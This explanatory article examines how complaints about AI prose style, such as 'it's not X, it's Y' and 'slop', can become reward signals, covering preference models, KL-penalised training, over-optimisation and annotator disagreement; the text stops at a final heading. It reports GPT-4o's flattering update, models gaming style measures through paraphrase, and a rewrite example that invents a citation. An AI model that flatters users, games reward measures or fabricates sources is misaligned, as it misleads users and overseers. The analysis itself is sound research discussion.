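# Turning user complaints about AI writing style into training signal

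## How a complaint about style becomes a reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually write fluently, but many readers find their prose tiresome. Critics often call it "slop", a loose term for text that reads as generic, low in value and machine-made. Each study defines the term in its own way. A narrower term, "tic", refers to a word, phrase, sentence pattern or gesture that a model uses far more often than the context calls for. Companies can change how their models write through further training, but that training uses examples and scores, so it can't use complaints directly. Developers and researchers have therefore looked for ways to turn complaints into usable forms, such as ratings, expert annotations, word lists or written scoring criteria.

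### One complaint, followed through

In the thread *Most annoying habit, can I make it stop?* on the user forum of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a user is tired of sentences like "You're not confused, you're seeking clarity." The user writes that the pattern appears even when the question was perfectly clear, and that it comes back after an explicit request to stop. Other users recognise it. One has banned it in the settings, the project instructions and an uploaded style guide, and estimates that this works about 75% of the time. Another defends it, saying that people who work in support and care reframe things this way all the time and that it is mostly harmless.

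Before a complaint like this can change a model, someone has to notice the habit, name it and measure it. The developer then has to turn the measure into training data or a reward, and release a new model for people to judge again. Something can be lost at each of these five steps.

Forum complaints about a phrase overrepresent the people it annoys, because those who like it or skim past it have no reason to start a thread. A few dozen posts are also a thin sample of users' preferences. In April 2025, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality cannot capture every preference among them.

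The habit then needs a name, and it already has several. *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026), an article in The Atlantic, lists "antithesis" and "metalinguistic negation" from academia, "contrastive phrasing" from a product manager at OpenAI, and "negative parallelism", the most popular. The academic terms cover only some forms of the construction. "Not just X but Y" adds to X, "it's not X, it's Y" replaces X, and "no A, no B, just C" is a third form. A name can also leave out half of the complaint. The forum user objected both to a sentence shape and to "unsolicited reframing", in which a chatbot explains to people what they really feel. A model that switched to "It sounds as though you are really looking for clarity" would comply with any ban on the shape but would still be reframing what the user said.

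Once a stylistic habit has a name, it is easy to count. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that Barron's found the phrasing in 208 corporate documents in 2025. It is harder to establish that a count captures what the complaint was about. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), which takes its title from the classical name for a speaker's self-correction, tested a simple Italian detector on 206 passages that two people had labelled by hand. The two agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the detector's hits, 45% were real, and it found 52% of the real cases. On model-written text 82% of its hits were real, but on human text only 17% were, because people mostly use "not" and "but" for ordinary contrasts. These false alarms matter because overuse is measured as a ratio to the human rate, which they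 tend to inflate.

The rate may also depend on genre. In a separate English comparison, Boggia found that three of Anthropic's Claude models used the figure about twice as often as human orators in speeches (33.5 against 14.9 times per ten thousand words) and far less often than people do in informal question-and-answer writing (1.3 against 8.2). Neither difference is statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, a single overall count would hide both differences by averaging them together.

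The next loss comes in training. After Boggia trained a small add-on for an open model on plainly worded responses, the model's use of the corrective construction fell from 75.4 to 1.7 times per ten thousand words of Italian. Human writers use it around 12 to 14 times in Italian speeches and argument, so the training had removed the legitimate corrections along with the empty ones.

Finally, the developer releases the new model, and people judge it by different measures from those that started the process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated tests, hands-on sessions by experienced staff, and A/B tests. In the A/B tests, a small share of users get the new version, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Before the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew within days for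 excessive flattery, the metrics looked good, but some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. Unless someone has written a test for the original complaint, the habit can return without showing up in the metrics.

### Three kinds of annoyance

"You're not lazy, you're exhausted" can irritate users because it is formulaic, because it flatters them, or because they have read dozens of similar sentences that month. These are separate problems for anyone collecting ratings.

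A rater can at least see a formula that repeats within one response. Boggia suggests that three or more such frames in a short passage are a strong sign of generated text. But the rater may not mark them down, because the construction also sounds confident and incisive.

Flattery is also visible in a response, but the person rating the response is often the one being flattered. Researchers call flattery or agreement sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable response.

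Repetition across many responses is hard to turn into a reward, because a rater who sees only one of the responses may find nothing wrong with it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 responses from each model to each prompt, and scored how close the responses were in meaning. In 79% of cases the average similarity was above 0.8, while randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group were about weavers.

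Fiction has the same problem with character names. Elara and Elias recur across machine-written stories, but a reader can't see that from a single story. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measures the chance that two characters drawn at random from a large set of stories share a name. The chance averaged 7.3% with no attempt to prevent repetition. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) similarly remarks that one "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming, although its models used goblin metaphors oddly often.

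Raters miss repetition because they are asked to score one response, or to pick the better of two responses to one prompt, without considering the other forty-nine. More careful raters would not help. The people who can detect repetition are those who use the product every day, which is one reason complaints about it appear in forum threads while the ratings look fine.

### The stages of training

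A base model is trained only to continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Because it has not been trained to answer and then stop, the model completes the sentence with George W. Bush and continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a treaty on plant varieties.

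Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example responses written by people or earlier models. Preference training then pushes it towards responses that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style, so it is the natural place to look for the cause of a style problem and to fix it.

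People cannot rate the enormous number of responses that a model writes during training, so developers first train a second model to predict their choices. This is the reward model. It gives each response a a number r, and developers usually fit those numbers with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores 0.2 higher than the other has a 55% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and the data behind them record which response someone chose but not why.

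Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less. In practice developers add several reward signals together, and OpenAI notes that their relative weights shape the behaviour that comes out at the end. To keep the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, developers commonly charge it for moving away from where it started. The quantity to maximise is then

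average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero when nothing has changed. β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

### What a small bonus does

This objective has an exact solution. The best new model gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(r/β)

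*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that the distribution above, the target, is the unique best choice. The objective can be rewritten as a constant minus β times the divergence of the new model from the target. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest only when the new model matches the target. The target has the form physicists call the Boltzmann distribution, which researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

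Suppose "it's not X, it's Y" appears in 2% of the starting model's responses, and the reward model adds a bonus b to any response containing it. Suppose also that responses with and without the phrase are alike in every other way that affects the score. The solution then multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(b/β). With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. Odds of 2 to 98 become roughly 14.8 to 98, so the phrase appears in about 13% of responses.

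Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% preference, which is too slight for anyone reading the comparisons one by one to notice. It could even come from raters who are sharply divided. If 55 raters in 100 mildly like the phrase, 45 loathe it, and each votes accordingly on otherwise equal responses, the reward model still learns a bonus of 0.2, because the comparisons record only which response each rater preferred and not how strongly.

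The result is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.2 the phrase reaches only 5%, while at 0.05 it reaches 53%. A second round of training at β = 0.1, starting from the 13% model with the same bonus, would also bring it to 53%. A penalty of 0.2 at β = 0.1 lowers the rate from 2% to about 0.3%. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and a reward model seldom contains an isolated bonus for one phrase, so these figures show how strong the effect can be but can't be used to predict how a particular product will behave.

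### Over-optimisation

When the phrase appears in 2% of responses, it may well deserve its bonus. Someone who reads twenty responses a day sees it about once every two and a half days, and it has some force. At 13%, the same reader sees it two or three times a day. The reward model learned the 0.2 bonus from comparisons made when the phrase was rare, and still adds it every time, so the measured score rises while readers tire of the phrase. This is over-optimisation, which means pushing a score so far that the quality it stood for stops improving or gets worse.

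Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised against the smaller models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they optimised by drawing many responses and keeping the one with the best score, the gain in gold score followed the form d × (A − B × d), where d is the square root of the divergence and A and B are constants. The gain peaks at d = A/2B and returns to zero at d = A/B. Penalising divergence did not help much in their reinforcement learning runs. It had a similar effect to stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

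They also assign the gold score, their measure of true quality, to one response at a time, so it doesn't capture how readers tire of repetition. For a tic, the real peak therefore probably comes sooner than such a curve suggests.

More preference data moves the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, again used a large model in place of human raters and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, because they write the exponent in the solution above as β times the reward.) Unlimited data would not solve the whole problem. Annotators tend to favour text that already has high probability under a base model, even when choosing between equally correct responses, so a perfectly estimated reward can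 still favour conventional text, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

### What the evidence has to answer

Any proposal for turning complaints into training signal has to consider whether the signal is representative. Forum users, paid annotators and people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons are different groups, and averaging judgements within a group hides disagreement among its members. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements on each example and found that reward models, and language models used as judges, matched human ratings less well where the annotators' preferences diverged.

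A model can game the measure, because in training it will drift towards any wording that scores well, including wording the measure overlooks. Boggia warns that paraphrasing easily gets around a crude block on the words that usually open the construction.

Penalizing a tic may create new ones. Characters in a story still need names, and when Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of forbidden names, the stories converged on others. The share of names that real people have fell by more than half.

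## What public complaints about AI prose record

Most complaints about AI prose are unsolicited. Readers leave them under strangers' comments, in book reviews and on Wikipedia pages, usually without thinking about training a model. These readers can notice repetition that raters miss, but nobody selected them or the texts, or asked them to judge the style separately from the subject, the writer or their feelings about machines. A developer therefore has to find out what prompted the complaints before using them.

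### Which comments draw an accusation

Complaints on forums are often accusations that another user's comment came from a chatbot. In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) analysed 25 million comments posted between 2023 and 2026 on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They had a language model judge 7,500 sampled accusations, and coded 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was trying to do.

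The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites. Older words for fake enthusiasm, such as "shill" and "astroturf", did not rise similarly, which counts against the idea that users had just grown more suspicious of each other. "Slop" now accounts for 94% of the insulting mentions. The purpose also shifted from mockery towards protest and gatekeeping, in which the accuser treats the other person as someone who doesn't belong in the discussion.

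The most important result for training comes from Miklian and Katsos, who compared comments that had been accused of being AI-written with matched comments that had not. Prose features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human-written comments people accused.

Suppose a developer built preference data from such accusations anyway, pairing each accused comment with its match and treating the match as better. Suppose also that the reward is just w × (number of em dashes), with w fitted using the Bradley-Terry formula. If the accused comments contain as many dashes on average as their matches, the best-fitting w is zero, so the reward model learns nothing about dashes, however often the accusers mention them. With more features, it would learn whatever else separates the two groups, which might be an unpopular opinion or a newcomer's ignorance of local manners,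 and reinforcement learning would steer the language model away from that.

The test covers only comments that people wrote. Accusations against comments written by a chatbot may follow the familiar features more closely. But a developer who collects accusations gets both kinds, without proof of who wrote what, so the false ones dilute any signal in the accurate ones.

Better style would not resolve other complaints, such as objections to content being made by a machine or promoted by platforms. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) studied what ordinary users mean by "slop" in 516 Reddit posts and comments. Most of the material concerned videos and images, so complaints about visual defects such as fused limbs have little bearing on prose, but some of the other objections do apply. Posters were tired of seeing the same thing repeatedly and blamed the platforms for pushing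 it into their feeds. Some rejected content simply because a machine had made it. Under an AI image about accepting trans children, one poster wrote "Good message bad execution", and another wanted a human artist to redraw it. Not everyone objected, and Li and Banks coded enjoyment 68 times and rejection over origin 35 times.

### Opposite complaints from students and editors

Editors of English Wikipedia can tag a page as "AI-generated" and optionally give a reason. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues collected 11,882 of these tags, placed by 797 editors between October 2024 and September 2026, for *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026). About half included a reason. The researchers compared this data with 74 surveys in which high-school students and undergraduates in Vermont described in their own words what makes writing seem AI-generated.

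Over 90% of the students felt that they could at least sometimes recognize AI text, but the signs they named contradicted each other. Some named flowery words and long sentences, others plain words and short ones. Some took mistakes as a sign of AI, and others took the absence of mistakes as one. One student wrote that AI text lacks opinions and, in another answer, that it is "very direct".

The students agreed much more about neutrality, describing AI writing as "super neutral", unemotional and noncommittal. The Wikipedia editors most consistently complained of the opposite, giving reasons such as "promotional tone", "too enthusiastic" and "undue emphasis on significance".

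Training on the editors' complaints would produce a different model from training on the students' complaints. If a user asked for a few lines about a small town's old theatre, a model trained on the editors' complaints would give the opening date and the number of seats and leave out any claim that the building stands as a testament to local culture, which suits an encyclopedia. If the user then asked whether the theatre was worth an evening, the same model would give more dates and no answer. A model trained on the students' complaints would give an opinion and show some warmth, which suits the second question, but Wikipedia editors could tag an article written that way.

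Pooling the two sets would not produce a sensible compromise. If a developer counted every item equally, the editors' tags would make up 99% of the data and the students' preference would have almost no effect. If the developer instead gave the groups equal weight, and both felt equally strongly, the reward for opinions from one group would cancel the penalty from the other, and training would not change how often the model gives opinions. A reward model that takes the request as input along with the response can learn to favour opinions in conversation and penalise them in encyclopedia articles. This requires a record of the setting of each complaint, which a bare list of disliked features leaves out.

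### A mismatch with the setting

Morgenstern and colleagues explain the contradiction by context. A balanced, detached reply looks wrong between friends, who expect each other to care, while an encyclopedia's readers expect detachment and find enthusiasm out of place. On this account, readers react to a mismatch between a text and its setting, which linguists call pragmatic infelicity, and attribute it to AI.

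The respondents' wording supports this. They often wrote "overly formal" or "too detailed" rather than just "formal" or "detailed", and one student found dashes "kinda out of place" in an informal conversation. Markdown, a plain-text code for bold type and headings, is an example from the editors' complaints. Chatbot windows display it as formatting, but Wikipedia uses a different code, so pasted Markdown leaves stray symbols on the page. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found a similar pattern with simulated Reddit threads. Participants gave politeness, formality and the lack of slang and swearing as signs of AI, although all of these are normal in a letter from a bank.

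Context probably doesn't explain everything. The editors were justifying decisions about particular pages, while the students were mostly describing AI writing from memory, and the two groups may have had different models and kinds of text in mind. Morgenstern and colleagues sorted the editors' reasons under 472 labels and counted 158 of them as claims of mismatch. The others include invented citations and broken links, which would be faults in any context.

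Training a model to avoid the accusation altogether could remove useful content, as one survey question suggests. The students read an exchange about "ghosting", or cutting off contact without explanation. Person A says it is never acceptable, and Person B answers that it can be a way to set a boundary when someone's safety is at risk. A replies, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students pointed to B's dashes or balanced tone. Others thought A was trying to shut B down, which resembles the gatekeeping on Reddit and Hacker News. A penalty on replies like B's might remove the dashes, but it could just as easily remove the point about safety, which A did not want to hear.

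### From reasons to links

The reasons Wikipedia editors gave for their tags became less informative during 2026, which makes the later ones less useful for training. In January and February, 63% to 78% of tags had a reason of at least four words. By August and September, only 20% to 26% did, and 30% to 45% of all tags had only a link. The median number of features an editor named in a written reason fell from five in January to two in August.

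The links changed too. Through April, more than 94% of the reasons that cited an outside authority pointed to a shared guide, Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing. From July, most of them pointed to a noticeboard where editors coordinate the cleanup of AI text. A developer could turn a reason like "promotional tone" into a written criterion, but would learn from a noticeboard link only that other editors have already noticed the page. The change may be harmless for Wikipedia, since the noticeboard discussion can contain the evidence, but anyone who collects only the tags will miss that evidence.

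The guide also narrows what editors write. Morgenstern and colleagues fitted a standard formula for vocabulary growth, known as Heaps' law, to the reasons:

V = K × N^β

In the formula V = KN^β, N is the number of words written so far, V is the number of different words among them, and K and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the text. They found a β of 0.44 for reasons that cite the guide and 0.60 for those that don't, so doubling the text increases the number of different words by about 36% with the guide and 52% without it.

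Of the 797 editors, 66 had both placed tags and edited the guide. They add what they notice to the guide, and later editors look for what it lists. Two taggers may therefore agree because they read the same guide, so a developer should give their agreement less weight than agreement between two readers who had never seen it.

### A public catalogue and its copies

Wikipedia's guide, maintained by volunteers from a cleanup project, is probably the most detailed public collection of complaints about AI prose. It groups the habits under headings such as undue emphasis on significance, lists "words to watch" for each, and quotes real examples from Wikipedia pages. It attributes the habits to models replacing specific facts with statistically common praise. For example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry", which loses information whatever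 the reader's taste in prose.

The editors warn that their list describes what they have observed on Wikipedia and does not set rules. They add that some signs may not apply elsewhere and that people write this way too. The editors also ask readers not to treat the signs as the problem itself, because removing them can hide deeper faults and make AI text harder to detect.

Other people have nevertheless turned the list into rules. Chen's *Humanizer* converts it into instructions that an AI agent loads when a user wants a text to sound human. Morgenstern and colleagues counted over 63,400 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, on the project in November 2026. Nous Research installs a version by default in its Hermes agent. That version describes 34 patterns, most with a sentence before and after repair, and also has the agent check its own prose for them. Prompting a model with these instructions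 leaves the model itself unchanged, but a developer could also train a model on the repaired sentences.

Wikipedia's editors object to opinion and enthusiasm, but Chen instructs the agent to "have opinions" and lists text that reads like a Wikipedia article among the symptoms of soulless writing. Chen also recommends lines such as "I genuinely don't know how to feel about this", which could become a tic of their own if many agents used them.

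Some of the repairs also illustrate the danger that the Wikipedia editors warn about. One sample text vaguely cites experts who consider a river important to its ecosystem. The repaired version mentions several endemic fish species in the river and cites a 2019 survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, neither of which appears in the original. Chen also tells the agent to preserve the meaning, but a model that imitated this example would learn to replace a vague source with an invented one, and invented citations are among the worst faults that Wikipedia's editors report.

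A filter built on the same guide had a simpler problem, false alarms. The documentation of *de llm* (2026), a tool that searches drafts for such patterns, describes a test on a real scientific paper. The tool found eight em dashes, of which two were worth fixing. Of the others, three were in code comments, one was a placeholder in a table and two were between numbers. A reward that counted dashes would penalize all eight. To avoid such false alarms, the tool begins by skipping code, tables and quotations.

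Copied lists go out of date as well. *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, from the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, quotes a researcher named Reinhart, who found that some patterns he had identified in earlier versions of ChatGPT had shrunk or disappeared in later ones. Wikipedia's editors know this from practice, and about 16% of their stated reasons linked the text to models from a particular year.

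### Who complains, and who stays silent

A small minority of users can write most of the posts about a phrase. Suppose 5% of users dislike it and one in a hundred of them posts a complaint, while one in five thousand of the other users posts to defend it. Complaints then make up 72% of the posts. If half of all users disliked the phrase, the figure would be 98%. Both forums would look hostile, although the annoyance is ten times as common in the second case. Li and Banks acknowledge such self-selection in their own sample, and add that searching for "AI slop" favours people who already use the term.

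A large number of complaints can come from a few people. Three editors placed about 70% of the Wikipedia tags whose author the researchers could identify. Even if those three had placed equal shares, two tags drawn at random would come from the same person about 16% of the time, roughly as often as if six people had split all the tagging equally. The 74 student surveys may also come from as few as 44 people, because some students answered both before and after a workshop. To check their results, Morgenstern and colleagues redrew the Wikipedia trends with one reason per editor per month. The shift towards links remained, but it came later and was weaker.

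In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 Amazon reviews of one to three stars, from a sample of 78 bestsellers, and found that 4.4% suspected AI authorship. The share was 5.7% for gardening books and 35.1% for books about generative AI, though the latter is only 13 of 37 reviews. These are shares of unfavourable reviews, most of which Amazon ranked as helpful, so they can't be read as shares of all readers. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

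Many readers who don't complain may not mind AI writing, or may not notice it. AI writing on social media is associated with more engagement, according to *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026). Engagement is a poor measure of liking because angry replies count towards it, but this association would be surprising if most people were put off by AI writing as soon as they saw it.

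Complaints also spread from person to person. The students contradicted each other on most features but rarely on the em dash, which newspapers and magazines had discussed at length. On Wikipedia, the three busiest taggers were the first to give only a link, and other editors took up the habit about two months later. A rise in complaints about dashes may therefore mean that models are using more of them or that more people have learned to notice them. An equally irritating habit without a catchy name will attract fewer complaints. Human writers also change their style in response to these memes. WHYY describes Jenny Campbell, who gave up em dashes and began putting mistakes into her writing because people kept accusing her of using AI. If many people do the same, the rates in human writing that researchers use as a baseline for measuring overuse will also shift.

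Most of this evidence is in English. Reddit and Hacker News are mainly English-language forums, the tags come from English Wikipedia, and the students live in Vermont. The lists have spread beyond the language of the complaints behind them. A Chinese edition of Chen's instructions cites the same Wikipedia guide as its basis, but the English list targets capital letters in headings and phrases ending in "-ing", and Chinese has neither. A developer would have to ask Chinese readers which habits irritate them, or collect their complaints.

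### Complaints as fault reports

A user can still be right about a fault even if the complaint doesn't show how many other people mind it. Software companies treat bug reports this way. If one user shows that a spreadsheet adds up wrongly, that user has found an error, even if nobody else noticed. Dibia found both weak and strong complaints in the book reviews. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic writing. In a few cases, several reviewers of the same book independently gave checkable evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist.

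Even the shorthand may contain something useful. Reviews that suspected AI complained more about shallow content than other critical reviews did, by 0.9 standard deviations, a large difference. A reviewer who wrongly suspects AI can still be right that a book is shallow. Reducing shallowness is a better goal for developers than avoiding suspicion, because a model could learn to avoid suspicion while its writing stayed just as shallow.

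A fault can also be worth fixing even if few people mind it. If only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users disliked a phrase, that would still be millions of people. To learn whether the share is 1% or 40%, the developer needs to ask a sample that includes people who never complained. It also needs to count how often the habit appears in the model's output, as OpenAI did after complaints led it to check for verbal tics. Both steps work better if someone has kept the original passage and the request that produced it.

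Preference training also needs a better version of the passage to compare with the one the user rejected, and complaints seldom provide it. Someone who writes "slop" under a paragraph almost never rewrites it, so somebody else has to write the better version, and even professional readers disagree about what it should look like.

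## What professional readers mark when asked

Professional readers can mark the exact words at fault, name the fault and sometimes suggest a better version. User complaints usually lack these details. Researchers have collected such marks from copy-editors and creative writers, and used the creative writers' corrections to train a reward model.

### Seven faults

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people from fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy to define slop and list its signs. Nine mentioned irrelevant content, seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. Only two mentioned formulaic templates, although formulas like "it's not X, it's Y" are what people complain about on forums. The researchers sorted the answers into seven faults under three themes.

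| Theme | Fault | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words that carry little information |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that does not answer the question or serve the text's purpose |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading statements |
| Information quality | Bias | A one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one |
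| Style quality | Structure | Repeated words and formulaic patterns |
| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organisation that makes the text hard to follow |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language, or a voice that does not suit the occasion |

The experts who mentioned bias mostly meant that the writing lacked a point of view, as in a film review that gives the star rating and the budget but no opinion. The Vermont students had made the same complaint.

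Five professional copy-editors tried the scheme on ten news articles and ten short answers, then met to compare notes. They had disagreed more about what the labels meant and how many to apply than about which passages were bad. Three of them, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, then read 71 articles and 41 answers each. The articles averaged 871 words. Some were written by people, some by models, and some by models instructed to avoid the obvious signs of AI. The answers averaged 55 words and came from models responding to real search queries. For each text, the editor first decided whether it was slop as a whole, then highlighted the faulty passages. Under the guidelines, a text wasn't slop merely because a model wrote it.

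### Agreement on passages but not on verdicts

All three editors read the same 45 articles and 10 answers. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of what one editor highlighted also fell within the other's highlights. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because they aren't corrected for chance and they count it as perfect agreement when neither editor marked a text. One editor also highlighted roughly four times as much of each article as another, which makes overlap more likely.

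The editors barely agreed on which texts were slop overall. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across the three pairs, and a second measure, Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. On news alone, the best pair reached 0.29 on kappa and 0.42 on AC1, but the worst pair had a kappa of −0.15.

Both measures compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

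Kappa and AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement, as Honda and Ohyama (2020) explain in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Kappa uses the agreement expected if two readers gave their verdicts at random, each at their own usual rate. If the first calls a share p₁ of texts slop and the second a share p₂, they agree by chance with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). AC1 is based on the assumption that readers guess on only some of the texts, and it estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of p₁ and p₂.

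Suppose two readers each call 36% of texts slop, the editors' average, and agree on 55% of texts. Their kappa is only 0.02, because chance agreement under kappa is 0.36² + 0.64², or about 54%. Their AC1 is 0.17, because chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%.

Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can look poor when few texts receive a label. But 36% of texts is not especially few, and the counts behind this example suggest that the lower score is fair. Out of 200 texts, each reader calls 72 slop. They agree on 110 texts, of which both call 27 slop and 83 not slop. So when the first reader calls a text slop, the second agrees 27 times out of 72, or 37.5% of the time. The second reader calls 36% of all texts slop, so knowing that the first reader called a text slop barely helps predict whether the second did.

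Such a label makes a poor training target. A reward model that learned the first reader's verdicts perfectly would match the second reader on 55% of texts, while a model that never labelled anything slop would match on 64%. Turning the verdicts into preference pairs doesn't help much. If a developer pairs a text the first reader calls slop with one that reader passes, the second reader will often give both the same verdict. When the second reader's verdicts differ, the two readers favour the same text only about 53% of the time. More verdicts from the first reader would only help the model predict that reader's taste. The developer would need more readers to find out how much of that taste other people share.

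The labels for particular faults are less reliable than they may appear. Shaib and colleagues consider the labels for density, factuality, bias and coherence reliable because their AC1 scores are above 0.5. But none of the seven faults has a kappa above 0.18. AC1 gives a higher score than kappa for agreement on a rare label, and the editors marked factual errors and bias in only about a third of the texts.

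### Faults that went with the verdict

The more passages the editors highlighted in a text, the more likely they were to have called it slop. The correlation was 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the short answers. The instructions account for some of this, because they asked for highlights after a "yes" and made them optional after a "no".

The faults associated with a verdict of slop varied with the kind of text. In news articles, they were poor coherence, unsuitable tone, low density, irrelevance and bias. In the short answers, they were mainly factual errors and poor structure. Shaib and colleagues suggest that a 55-word answer may be too short to show problems of density, relevance or tone. A reward fitted to the news verdicts would therefore put too little weight on factual accuracy if it were used to train a search assistant.

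The editors also differed from each other. In news, one editor's verdicts correlated with low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias, and another's correlated only with low density. None of the seven faults reliably predicted the third editor's verdicts.

### Automatic substitutes for the editors

To use judgements like these in training, a developer needs an automatic substitute for the editors. Shaib and colleagues first tried standard text metrics, such as readability formulas and how far a text can be compressed, which indicates repetition. They found no reliable metric for some of the most important faults, including irrelevance and incoherence. Their best predictor used only grammatical features, such as how deeply clauses nest and how long the noun phrases are. Given one text labelled slop and one that was not, it ranked them correctly 64% to 68% of the time, compared with 50%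 for guessing.

They also gave the editors' guide to three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, and asked for the same overall verdict. The models' kappa with the human labels was between −0.01 and 0.03. The editors agreed with each other about as little, so the low kappa alone doesn't show that the models are worse judges. But the models called only 3% to 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about 35% slop.

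The models' highlights are stronger evidence against the models. GPT-5 found less than a fifth of what the editors had marked, and less than a fifth of what it highlighted matched their highlights. When the researchers asked it about one fault at a time, it marked 374 passages, compared with 135 marked by people, and its passages were about half as long. A small model trained on human highlights did better, but only about a third of what it marked matched what people had marked. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

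### Corrections as preference pairs

A highlight shows where a fault is but not what should replace it. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) therefore paid writers to fix the faults. They collected 1,057 paragraphs by human authors, about three-quarters of them from fiction in The New Yorker, and had a model turn each into a writing instruction. They then split the instructions equally among three models, which wrote one paragraph per instruction and were told to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

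Eighteen writers with graduate training in creative writing edited the results. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and labelled each with one of seven faults. The most common were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and cliché (17%), and the proportions were similar for all three models. The writers earned $100 for every 25 paragraphs, so each corrected paragraph cost about $4.

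Each edit produces a preference pair in which the corrected paragraph beats the original. The two paragraphs differ only where the writer changed something, whereas two responses in an ordinary comparison can differ in dozens of ways and may both be bad. Suppose for simplicity that a paragraph's reward is the sum of its sentences' rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two paragraphs' rewards, so the unchanged sentences cancel out and the model learns only from the changed ones, such as a sentence from which the writer cut a cliché.

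Writers who edit many paragraphs can also notice repetition that someone rating a single response would miss. One, a magazine editor, emailed the researchers to point out how often "seem to" appeared before a verb, and said "amplified" was better than "seemed to amplify".

However, the writers did not agree on how to repair a passage. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs. On average, 57% of the text one writer marked was also marked by another, but only 23% was marked for the same fault. All three objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and wrote "The numbers stared back". Another also called it a cliché, but replaced it with numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height". The third called it unnecessary and deleted it. A model trained on all three edits would learn to avoid the riddle simile, but the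 edits conflict on whether plain or elaborate writing should replace it.

To test whether the edits helped, 12 of the writers ranked the original, a writer's edit and a model's edit for 200 paragraphs, without knowing which was which. They never judged paragraphs they had edited. They put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is modest, because three people ranking at random would score about 0.33.

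The model's edits ranked in between, with an average rank of 1.99. This was the same whether a writer or the model chose the passages to fix, so Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that the quality of the rewriting was limiting the results.

### A reward model trained on the corrections

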